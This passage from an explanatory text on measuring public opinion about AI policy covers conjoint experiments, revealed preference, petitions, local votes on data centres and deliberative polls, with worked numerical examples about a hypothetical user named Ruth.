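Real laws combine several features, and someone who likes a law's aim may dislike the agency that would enforce it. A *conjoint experiment* separates these preferences by asking people to choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each package specified whether the rules aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would be national or international.

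Each respondent compared nine pairs of packages, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, a short text described the benefits and risks. Respondents chose the package they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced the usual summary of these choices, the *average marginal component effect*. This is the average change in the probability that people choose a package when one of its features changes and everything else varies at random. Because researchers assign the features at random, they can estimate the effect by subtraction. If people choose 56% of the packages that aim at safety and 44% of those that aim at innovation, the effect of safety is 12 percentage points.

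The table gives the effects in percentage points. An asterisk marks those too small to rule out chance.

| | Safety rather than innovation | Governments rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
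| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

Safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features. The two packages in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time, so the aim couldn't affect those choices. When one package offered safety and the other innovation, people must have picked safety about 61% of the time. That is a clear lead, but much smaller than in Quinnipiac's poll, where 81% of Americans said safety should come before innovation.

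Lundgren and Tallberg say that people in all seven countries put safety first, but the evidence for China and India is weak. The effects there became statistically significant only when the researchers dropped the weights that matched each sample to the population. Across all seven countries combined, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Many legislators belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much other people care about safety.

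The ratings show why forced choices are useful. The least popular combination, innovation-focused national rules written by technology firms, scored about 4.5 out of 7. The most popular, safety-focused international rules written by governments, scored about 4.8. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so a pollster who asked about either one alone could have reported that the public mildly supported it. Chinese respondents also rated everything higher than respondents elsewhere, probably because of how they use rating scales.

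When forced to choose, people picked the first package on the screen 56% of the time, whatever it contained. This suggests that some choices involved little thought, though randomising the packages keeps the order effect from biasing the averages.

The pooled sample preferred international rules, while Fathom found that only 34% of Americans support international coordination if it means giving up some US control. The results differ partly because the populations differ. Americans in the conjoint experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules. When the packages differed in level, they chose the international one about half the time. A Fox News poll from May 2026 found a very similar split, with 51% of voters wanting the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanting it to act independently.

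The named costs also differed. The conjoint experiment described international rules as ones "agreed internationally by many countries" and didn't mention lost control. Participants had said beforehand whether their country should help solve global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty, and those who said no showed almost no preference for international rules. This fits Fathom's result, since people who care about national control gain little from a foreign agreement that limits it.

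### When the average and the majority disagree

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the average marginal component effect can point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference, even if everyone answers rationally.

Suppose five voters compare four AI policy packages, each of which favours either safety or speed and sets either national or international rules. All five prefer international rules. Two voters choose the package that favours safety and consider the level of the rules only to break ties. The other three choose by the level of the rules and favour speed only to break ties. The table shows how often each voter would choose a given package over one drawn at random from the four, with a coin toss when the two are identical.

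| Package | Each of the two safety-first voters | Each of the three level-first voters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, international | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Safety, national | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Speed, international | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Speed, national | 12.5% | 37.5% |

A safety-first voter chooses safety packages 75% of the time on average and speed packages 25% of the time, so the effect of safety is +0.5. A level-first voter chooses safety packages 37.5% of the time and speed packages 62.5% of the time, so the effect is −0.25. The average effect over all five voters is (2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.25) / 5 = +0.05. This average is positive even though three of the five voters prefer speed when the packages are otherwise the same, so it does not show that most voters prefer safety.

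The political scientist Kirk Bansak and his co-authors, who include the three inventors of the measure, accept this arithmetic but reply that the average is useful for a different purpose. It predicts how a feature changes a candidate's or policy's share of the vote when the alternatives differ in several ways. The strength of people's preferences matters in such contests. Most voters are right-handed, for example, and might slightly prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but it almost never is, so a candidate's handedness hardly affects the result. A measure that counted only how many people preferred right-handers would make handedness look important.

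In the five-voter example, there are four possible contests between a safety package and a speed package. Speed wins three of them 3–2 and loses the fourth 5–0, because everyone prefers international rules with safety to national rules with speed. Safety gets 11 of the 20 votes but wins only one of the four contests. A party writing a manifesto on many issues would want to know safety's share of the votes, but a government planning a referendum on safety alone would want to know that three of the five voters prefer speed.

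The average is closely related to the Borda count. Both reward an option for every alternative it beats, so both give extra influence to people who put a feature at the top of their list. *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments* (Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis, 2026) explains that researchers can estimate the average more precisely by asking people to rank several packages instead of choosing one of two. Ranking three packages gives three comparisons instead of one. But greater precision wouldn't answer the critics, because researchers would still be estimating the same average.

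The seven-country result is in theory consistent with a majority for innovation. Suppose three-eighths of respondents always chose safety, while the other five-eighths chose innovation only when the packages were otherwise the same. The effect of safety would be about +57 points for the first group and −14 for the second, and the average would be +12.5, which is what Lundgren and Tallberg found. This isn't very likely, because the second group would also have to disagree among themselves about who should write the rules and at what level. Otherwise those features would have had large average effects, and neither did.

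Bansak and his co-authors recommend that researchers who want to know how many people prefer something ask them directly. Quinnipiac asked Americans directly, and most put safety first. Together, the poll and the conjoint results are strong evidence that most Americans prefer safety. They don't establish this for China or India, where the conjoint effects were close to zero.

### Costs left out and values people won't trade

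A pollster who writes a trade-off question decides which downside people will think about. When Fathom named the loss of US control, support for coordination fell. Change Research, an American polling firm, named a different downside when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might let China take the lead in AI (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

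Fathom summarised its results as showing that people want trustworthy AI but would not give up American leadership for it. The Change Research poll casts doubt on that. The fall from 47% to 34% was about who decides, and a voter may accept the United States falling behind under its own rules but not want other countries to help write them.

Answers depend on the alternatives a question offers as well as the costs it mentions. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation. When Gallup asked about developing AI with a small group of allies, with a larger group of allies or independently, only 19% of Republicans chose independently. Part of the gap may come from the difference between regulating AI and developing it, but "allies" also sounds much friendlier than "other countries", which could include China.

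Trade-off questions about AI also tend to include the downside of acting but not the downside of doing nothing. The phrase "even if it slows innovation" reminds people that safety checks may delay a new medicine, but not that an unchecked system may harm patients. Pollsters could ask half the sample that question and the other half whether they want faster innovation "even if it means fewer safety checks". If support for checks were about the same in both halves, the wording of the downside would matter little.

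Some people won't give up any amount of certain values for money or other ordinary goods. Psychologists call these values *protected*, or sacred. In a 2000 experiment, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues told people about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on saving a sick boy or on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the boy. But when he had to choose between two sick boys, they thought better of him for taking his time.

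People who think this way can find a trade-off question offensive. A parent might refuse to say how many months of delay a child's safety is worth, or might always choose the safer option, however long the delay. In a conjoint experiment, her choices would look the same as those of a parent who would accept less safety only to avoid a delay longer than any the experiment offered. The difference matters to a legislator because only the second parent might accept a weaker law in return for something else.

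Tetlock also found that people object less when both sides of a trade involve protected values. People asked whether to delay medical AI to protect patients' privacy might therefore give one answer if told the delay would cost hospitals money and another if told some patients would die waiting, even though both could be true.

Protected values are not always absolute. The psychologist Jonathan Baron found that many people who had called a value untradeable changed their minds after trying to think of cases where the benefits were large enough to justify giving some of it up. Others may keep refusing, and a forced choice would hide their refusal, just as it hides the indecision that Flanigan and Si studied. A pollster could let respondents decline the trade and ask why, which would help separate people who refuse any trade from those who think the one in the question gives up too much.

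## Revealed preference: what behaviour shows about AI policy

People who answer a survey question about a trade-off don't have to make that trade-off. Someone who tells a pollster she would wait six months for a safer chatbot can still use her current one the same day. Many economists therefore prefer to study what people do. But behaviour can be harder to interpret than a survey answer, because people do the same thing for very different reasons.

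### From choices to preferences

The American economist Paul Samuelson set out the theory of revealed preference in 1938. He wanted to explain what consumers buy without making claims about their minds. In his theory, a shopper who buys one thing when she could have bought another reveals a preference for the thing she bought.

Inferring someone's preferences from her choices works only if those choices are consistent. The basic condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that someone who chooses X when Y is also available must not choose Y on another occasion when X is also available. Suppose Ruth has $20 a month to spend. She buys a careful chatbot for $20, although a faster one costs $15. If the careful one later drops to $10 and she buys the fast one, still at $15, she violates the axiom, and an economist can't use her purchases to tell which she prefers.

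Sensible people sometimes violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer has taught the visitor something about the friend. Ruth might likewise accept a free chatbot, but refuse it if the company also offered a paid version to anyone willing to share medical records.

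Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman used this point to argue that preferences are states of mind and not just patterns of choice. If Ruth picks a chatbot because she wrongly believes it deletes her conversations, her choice doesn't show that she cares little about privacy.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reply that standard economics isn't about mental processes. More recently, the philosophers Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh have argued that economists often have good reasons, given their aims, to ignore the causes of choice. That seems right for predicting sales, since a company can forecast renewals without knowing why people renew, but a legislator does need to know why. If Ruth renews because she is happy with the product, a new rule may be unnecessary, but if she renews because she is wrong about her privacy, the company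 may need to disclose more.

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a broader objection in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. He complained that economists used one ranking to represent a person's choices, her welfare and her idea of what should be done. He argued that a person who really had only one ranking for all these purposes would be a fool, and that "the purely economic man is indeed close to being a social moron" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

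Sen pointed out that people also act from *commitment*, doing what they think is right when something else would suit them better. A nurse might use an AI note-taker she dislikes because her colleagues rely on the notes. The economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one personal and one ethical, but Sen objected that this doesn't settle what a person should do when the two conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings. Ruth may act on a ranking that puts convenience first but wish she acted on a more cautious one.

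Habit and limited options can also hide preferences. Ruth may open her chatbot every morning because she always has, or because her employer now expects more letters than she could write without it. And she can't choose most AI policies as a consumer. She can't buy an international treaty on AI, for example, so her purchases can't show whether she wants one.

### What people say they would pay

When people can buy a product, researchers can compare what they say with what they do. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) define *hypothetical bias* as the difference between what consumers say they would pay and what they would actually pay. If people say they would pay an extra $8 a month for an independently audited chatbot, but will pay only $4 when a company offers it, their stated price is twice the real one.

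Estimates of the usual gap between stated and actual prices vary a lot. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviewed 50 papers containing 159 comparisons and found that stated prices averaged 3.2 times actual ones. An earlier analysis of 28 studies found a median ratio of 1.35. A few of its comparisons had very high ratios, which raise a mean but hardly affect a median. If four studies found a ratio of 1.3 and a fifth found 10, the mean would be about 3 and the median 1.3.

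Pollsters therefore have no standard number for correcting their results. The ratio of 3.2 can't be used to adjust Quinnipiac's 86% support for safety standards, because it compares amounts of money, not numbers of supporters. But hypothetical bias is a good reason to distrust any precise sum that people say they would pay for safer AI.

### Using AI and disliking it

Americans seem to be using AI more and liking it less. The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 34%. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and 9% said it does more good than harm. Among adults under 30, the share who said "more harm" rose from 36% to 47%. Gallup cites research in which members of Gen Z grew more negative about AI even though they had adopted it.

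The contrast between growing use and worsening opinion is less clear over a longer period. In 2023, 40% saw more harm than good. Opinion then improved for two years while use was growing, before getting worse. In 2026, most people (52%) saw equal amounts of harm and good, which is not a hostile view.

Still, many people both use AI and want the government to regulate it more. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it, so at least 32% must belong to both groups. Even among the few who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little.

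These people's use of chatbots doesn't prove that their complaints are just talk, though an AI company could argue that it shows their real preference. Suppose 1,000 billing clerks, including Ruth, can use an AI tool to write appeals to insurers. Each clerk who uses it gains 5 because she finishes work sooner. But insurers respond to the extra appeals by demanding more paperwork from everyone, so each user leaves every clerk, including herself, worse off by 0.01.

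| | Ruth uses the tool | Ruth doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None of the others use it | 4.99 | 0 |
| All 999 others use it | −5 | −9.99 |

Ruth is better off by 4.99 if she uses the tool, whatever the others do. The same is true of every other clerk, so all 1,000 use it and each ends up at −5. Each would be at 0 if nobody used it, so they would all vote to ban the tool even though they all use it.

If each user instead does only 0.001 of harm to every clerk, all 1,000 still use the tool, but each ends up at +4 and would vote against a ban. An economist who knew only how many clerks used the tool couldn't distinguish this office from the other one. Ruth's use shows that the tool is worth more to her than the harm her own use does to her, but not whether she is better off when everyone has it. With all 1,000 using it, she is worse off once the harm per user passes 0.005, because the total harm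 to her then exceeds the 5 she gains.

Real clerks would differ in how much they gain from the tool. A clerk who gained 12 would end up at +2 with everyone using it, and would vote against the ban. The example also doesn't show that AI leaves its users worse off overall.

There is evidence that some digital products trap people in this way. In a 2023 experiment with American college students, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found that TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave the app for four weeks if other students stayed. They would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. Chatbots may not have the same effect, but measuring only how much time students spent on TikTok would not have revealed it.

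Counting use as approval would also give companies a reason to switch on AI features by default, which could make use a less reliable measure of approval.

### Consumers and citizens

The American philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in the 1980s that people want different things as consumers, thinking about themselves, than as citizens, thinking about what their community should do. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Most would have liked to visit the resort and few planned to visit the wilderness, yet they almost unanimously opposed letting Disney build there. Sagoff thought an economist could not capture this objection by measuring how much the students would pay to ski, because it was a judgement about what the country should protect.

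Self-interest is enough to explain why each clerk would vote for the ban. Sagoff's distinction matters more when people want a rule that does nothing for them. Ruth isn't looking for a job, but she may still think employers should tell applicants when AI evaluates them.

The two roles overlap. Shoppers pay extra for fair-trade coffee, and voters support tax cuts for themselves. A citizen's judgement is also not always better than a shopper's. Because a single vote almost never decides an election, a voter can follow her principles with little risk to her own interests, but she can also support a costly rule without thinking much about who will pay for it.

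Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed about 1,900 Americans online for a 2016 study of self-driving cars that is often cited as an example of this split. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to own a car that would protect its passengers. When they imagined a government rule requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to save more lives, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 out of 100, compared with 59 without the rule.

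The conflict in these surveys was between two kinds of stated opinion, since no one actually bought a car. The participants don't fit Sagoff's distinction perfectly, because they were also reluctant to have the government enforce the behaviour they thought moral. The researchers worried that such a rule could lead to more deaths overall by delaying the adoption of safer cars, a risk that a regulator would miss by looking only at the 76%.

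### Saying yes to a petition and signing it

When Ruth subscribes to a chatbot, she decides only whether she has one herself. She can sign a petition to express a view about what everyone should do, but that takes some effort and may mean putting her name on a public website.

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation in October and early November 2024. They offered respondents three Change.org petitions. One asked politicians to promote the technology, another asked them to protect workers from it, and the third asked for both. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one. About 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

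The other 13 may still have meant it. The polling company didn't let the researchers show the petition link straight away, so it appeared on the last screen, after several other questions. People then had to leave the survey and sign publicly. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that people wouldn't worry about being identifiable, but some probably worried anyway. The 3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people care about AI policy. In the group that read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and someone can sincerely want that without signing a petition.

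People who signed also chose differently from people who only said they would.

| Petition | Share of those willing to sign | Share of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Promote AI and automation | 27% | 12% |
| Protect workers | 38% | 36% |
| Do both | 36% | 52% |

The middle column covers only people who had read no political message, while the signatures come from the whole sample. Most of the rest of the sample had read a short statement by a fictitious politician, which was hopeful, gloomy or balanced. But these statements raised the balanced petition's share among people willing to sign by at most about 6 percentage points, too little to explain its lead in signatures. Perhaps people were less comfortable supporting AI in public. In a follow-up survey, respondents expected the hopeful petition to attract far fewer signatures than the other two.

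People who read the balanced statement, which described the future as uncertain, were 4 points more likely than people who read nothing to want politicians to intervene, but 3.5 points less likely to say they would sign a petition. They may have become surer that the government should do something and less sure what it should do. A campaigner who judged the statement only by willingness to sign would have wrongly concluded that it reduced support for action. The effects on policy opinions were gone about two months later, when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again.

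Battiston and colleagues calculate that a 3% signing rate across the whole population would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but few campaigns could put a petition in front of every American. The petitions were about jobs and the economy, and people saw them two years before the Hugging Face attack, so the experiment is weak evidence about how many people would sign a petition on AI safety today.

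### Votes on data centres

A ballot measure is closer to policy than a subscription or a petition because it can change the law for everyone in a town. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured limits in all but one, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*.

| What voters did | Measures |
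|---|---|
| Approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter-approval requirements or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps towards a data centre | 6 |
| Rejected a review requirement (the exception) | 1 |

The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where the review would have applied to certain other developments as well as data centres.

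In this case, people voted much as they had answered surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral, so 70% of those who took a side were opposed. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development in November. Opposition in Annenberg's surveys had grown by the summer, which could explain some of the difference. These percentages are consistent with 40 of the 41 measures going against data centres, because 70% opposition in every town would be enough to produce that result in all 41.

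So the opposition that surveys found was not just non-attitudes. Some of the measures are also good examples of governance targets. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that exceeds any of three limits an inspector could check: 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

But the votes can't settle national AI policy, because the places that voted were not a random sample. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which people organise where they are already angry, and a town that is happy with its data centre has little reason to hold a vote. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, including four in the city of Wilmington. Annenberg's survey is a better guide to national opinion.

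Many voters were also thinking about their power bills. Jamil Davis, who organises for the group Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Others worried about pollution and water, or about companies putting data centres in Black neighbourhoods. These are good reasons to vote against a data centre, but they have little to do with whether AI models need a licence. Grove City's limits would apply equally to a factory. Someone who welcomes a data centre for the tax revenue could still want strict rules for the models that run in it.

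Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding, so Mahoney goes too far in writing that, outside Harwood, voters either banned data centres or halted every planned facility. Even a binding ban may only move a data centre to the next town. Ruth could vote to keep one out of her town and still use a chatbot that runs on computers elsewhere. If every town banned data centres, they might all lose a service that most of their residents wanted to keep. A local vote can therefore have the same weakness as private use, because each town decides only for itself.

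### A ban that failed at the ballot box

Polls and votes agree less on some issues than they did on data centres. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies social movements, 47% of adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses. In 2024, voters in Denver rejected such a ban by nearly two to one.

The survey covered the whole country and the vote only one city, but the difference may come more from the survey question. Later replications found support close to 15%, so many of the original respondents had probably agreed with a vague idea without supporting an actual ban. People may also have felt that opposing slaughterhouses was the respectable answer. There is less reason to expect this effect with AI, and researchers who looked for it in answers about an AI pause didn't find it.

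Self-interest probably matters as well. Most Americans eat meat, and a national ban on slaughterhouses would threaten their supply. Denver's voters could still have bought meat from elsewhere, but the city's proposed ban would have closed a lamb slaughterhouse with about 160 workers. The data-centre measures mostly concerned buildings that didn't exist yet, so voters could block construction without putting anyone they knew out of work.

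A pause on more powerful AI models would be more like a data-centre ban in this respect, because Ruth would keep the chatbot she has. A law that took it away would be closer to the one Denver rejected. Polls showing support for a pause may therefore predict a real vote better than the slaughterhouse survey did, at least while people think they would lose little from a pause. Voters who expected the next models to bring a new medicine or a better job might think they would lose more.

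## Informed opinion: what people think after learning and discussion

A referendum on a data centre counts votes from people who studied the plans and from people who only saw the yard signs. A legislator might reasonably ask how the town would have voted if everyone had studied the plans. Researchers can answer this by teaching some people and then asking their opinion, or by using statistics to predict what better-informed people would say. Philosophers have taken a third approach, trying to define what a person would want if she knew everything relevant.

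### Learning, predicting and idealising

Ruth turned against the licensing bill after learning more about it. The main objection to relying on informed opinions like hers is that they depend on what people happen to learn. If Ruth had read about the Hugging Face attack and not about the delay to her office software, she might have kept supporting the bill. The order can matter too, since the first argument she hears may affect how she judges the next.

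The statistical method, used by Bartels and Althaus, predicts what less informed people would think if they knew more, based on the opinions of well-informed people like them. Suppose 40% of nurses are well informed about AI, and a licensing law has the support of 70% of those nurses and 50% of the rest. Actual support is 58% (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50), but the model predicts 70% if all nurses were well informed. This prediction may be wrong because people choose what to learn about. If the well-informed nurses follow AI news because they were already worried about AI, their worry may explain both their knowledge and their support, and teaching the other nurses about AI might change few minds.

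Philosophers have proposed a more demanding standard. In 1977 Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences from their true ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. He thought social policy should serve the true ones. The philosopher Peter Railton refined this idea in 1986. In his example, a sick traveller craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton held that the traveller's good is what a fully informed version of him would want his actual, ignorant self to want, which is clear fluids.

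The refinement matters for AI policy. A Ruth who knew everything wouldn't need a label warning that a chatbot stores medical records, but she would want the actual Ruth to have the label.

The main objection is that full information may not lead to one set of preferences. The philosopher David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can affect someone differently as a statistic, a picture or a story. David Sobel added that if a person sampled every life open to her, the early ones would change how she experienced the later ones. If two orders of learning would leave Ruth with different preferences, somebody has to decide which order counts, which is a further value judgement. There is also a political danger. In his 1958 lecture, Berlin warned that a ruler who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what they actually say.

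Nobody can interview a fully informed Ruth. Researchers can interview people who have learned something, and critics can inspect what those people read.

### How a deliberative poll works

The best-known way to do this is the deliberative poll. The American political scientist James Fishkin began developing it in the late 1980s and ran the first one in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). His Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University now runs many of these polls online. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

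1. Polling firms recruit a representative sample and pay people to take part. Researchers randomly assign them to a discussion group or a control group.
2. Everyone answers the opinion questions, usually on a scale from 0 to 10 with a "no opinion" option.
3. The discussion group receives a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. People discuss the proposals in online rooms of about 5 to 12. Software manages a queue of speakers, who get up to 45 seconds per turn, and the room can vote to move on.
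5. Each room writes and ranks questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in a session for all the rooms.
6. Both groups answer the opinion questions again.

Researchers use the control group to separate the poll's effect from that of other events during the same period. Suppose support for AI licensing rises from 50% to 62% in the discussion group and from 50% to 55% in the control group, perhaps because of a widely reported hack. The poll's effect is then about 7 points, the 12-point rise in the discussion group minus the 5-point rise in the control group.

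Answering the same questions twice can also change people's opinions. In two large polls that Meta commissioned, Goyal and colleagues found that opinions in the control groups moved closer together without any briefing or discussion. Had there been no control groups, researchers could easily have credited discussion for this change. In the discussion groups, opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others.

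Goyal and colleagues also measured whether discussion changed who agreed with whom. Suppose Ruth, her neighbour and her colleague rate a licensing law 8, 5 and 2. If they later rate it 7, 5 and 3, they have moved closer together but kept their order. If they rate it 5, 7 and 3, the average and spread are the same as in the first case, but Ruth and her neighbour have changed places. *Kendall's tau* measures this by subtracting the share of pairs that changed order from the share that kept it. It is 1 in the first case and about 0.33 in the second, where two of the three pairs kept their order. The discussion groups had a lower tau than the control groups on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other, so participants weren't all just moving towards the average. But a lower tau doesn't prove that they reasoned well, because confusion would also make people change places.

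Transcripts from another event, run with 38 American colleges in 2021, give some idea of what changes people's minds. Researchers used an AI model to classify 6,232 statements. Groups that expressed more support for a proposal shifted further towards it, especially when speakers justified their views. Whether speakers said anything new made no comparable difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the measure of justification counted anecdotes, so a moving story about one patient could score well even if the case was very unusual.

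### Deliberative polls on AI

An early deliberative poll on AI covered three government uses: deciding where to place refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and granting parole. According to CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses Fishkin's lab, participants became more supportive overall after they learned about these uses. The poll had a control group, so the change probably wasn't just an effect of answering twice. The result may not hold for other uses, or for participants given different information.

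In 2023, Meta commissioned a poll about chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Participants discussed questions such as whether chatbots should draw on a user's past conversations and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. Afterwards, participants thought better of AI's impact, especially if they had known little about AI before, and the attitudes of users and non-users moved closer together. But it is hard to tell from this change which rules people want, because someone can learn both that AI helps doctors and that it needs testing.

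In October 2025, Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a poll based much more closely on a real law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how participants discussed proposals from Colorado's AI act, which covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots. The topics included consumers' rights, the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems, and AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing.

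| Sample | Discussion group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 202 | 273 |
| Colorado | 52 | 67 |

The Colorado group is too small for precise estimates. If half of a random sample of 52 people support a rule, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, compared with about 7 points for a sample of 202. Researchers can measure changes in opinion more precisely by comparing the same people's answers before and after the discussion. Even so, Colorado's legislators would learn little from a 55% majority among 52 people.

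Colorado's legislature has since replaced the law with *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm ZwillGen describes the new version as much weaker. It covers fewer systems, requires less notice to consumers and drops the original act's governance duties, including risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. Participants who approved of the original act may not approve of its replacement, and someone who accepted a narrow definition of AI because the duties were strict might now want a wider one.

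The following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about using them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of assuming them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

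The finding about approval shows what discussion can add to an ordinary survey. If a pollster asked Ruth whether an AI agent should manage her bank account, she could only say yes or no. In a discussion, she could say yes, provided that the agent asks her before moving any money. An engineer could build that condition into the agent and an inspector could test it, so it is much closer to a governance target than a yes or no.

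### Briefing people inside a questionnaire

Deliberative polls are expensive because researchers have to bring people together for hours. The Program for Public Consultation uses a cheaper method that leaves out the discussion. For its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 1,202 adults completed an online questionnaire in July and August 2025, which took about 20 minutes. They read a background briefing and then several proposals. For most proposals, they rated arguments on both sides before giving their own view.

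One proposal would require companies to test AI programs before using them for decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and medical claims. The first argument for it, that governments should prevent harm and not just react to it, convinced 83% of respondents at least somewhat. The first argument against it, that excessive caution would slow innovation and raise prices, convinced 60%. At least 43% must therefore have found both convincing (83 + 60 − 100). We would expect this overlap from both Zaller's theory and value pluralism. After five arguments on each side, 79% favoured the proposal, but only 70% rated it above 5 on a scale where 5 meant "just tolerable". At least 9 points of the support therefore came from people who considered the proposal just tolerable or worse.

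The Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults about similar proposals again in February 2026 and published the results in *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

| Proposal | In favour, 2025 | In favour, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI before it makes important decisions about people | 79% | 78% |
| Let the government audit such AI once it is in use | 78% | 74% |
| Require labels on deepfakes | 80% | 86% |
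| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
| Seek a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 79% |

These results are more useful to a legislator than evidence of a general wish for regulation, because the proposals are specific and respondents had considered objections. Support also crossed party lines. But in 2025 the programme didn't measure opinions on the proposals before the briefing and had no unbriefed control group, so it can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. The percentages are similar to those in ordinary polls, so perhaps the briefing made little difference or moved equal numbers of people in each direction.

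Each side had the same number of arguments about testing, but those in favour were more vivid. They described a state fraud program that had wrongly accused thousands of people, insurers' software that had denied people treatment, and a bank's program that had rejected women and minorities more often than human loan officers would. None of the arguments against testing described a comparable case, such as a patient who had to wait for a useful product because of a slow regulator. An argument in favour also came first in each pair. The programme could measure the effects of order and vividness by reversing the order for half its sample and adding real cases to the arguments against testing.

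Even a perfectly balanced briefing does not let participants hear from one another. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that information can sometimes backfire, whereas moderated discussion among people with different views seems to reduce polarisation. A participant can skim an argument on a screen, but it is harder to ignore a man in her group who has lost his job to software.

### Learning from a briefing or from a boss

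Ruth might reply that using AI every day has taught her more than any briefing could. An experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, tested whether experience of AI changes opinions about policy. In February 2023, researchers asked American workers on the site whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as who gets food stamps or parole. The workers then applied for a better-paid task. The researchers told some that an algorithm had decided on their application, and others that a named staff member had. Within each group, some got the task they wanted, for $3, and some got a less attractive one, for $1.

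The two tasks were secretly part of the same study. Workers read eight short comments by experts and judged their tone. The comments were mostly hopeful about AI for some workers, mostly gloomy about it for others, and about fashion for the rest. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked about algorithms in government again, and 1,502 people completed this final survey.

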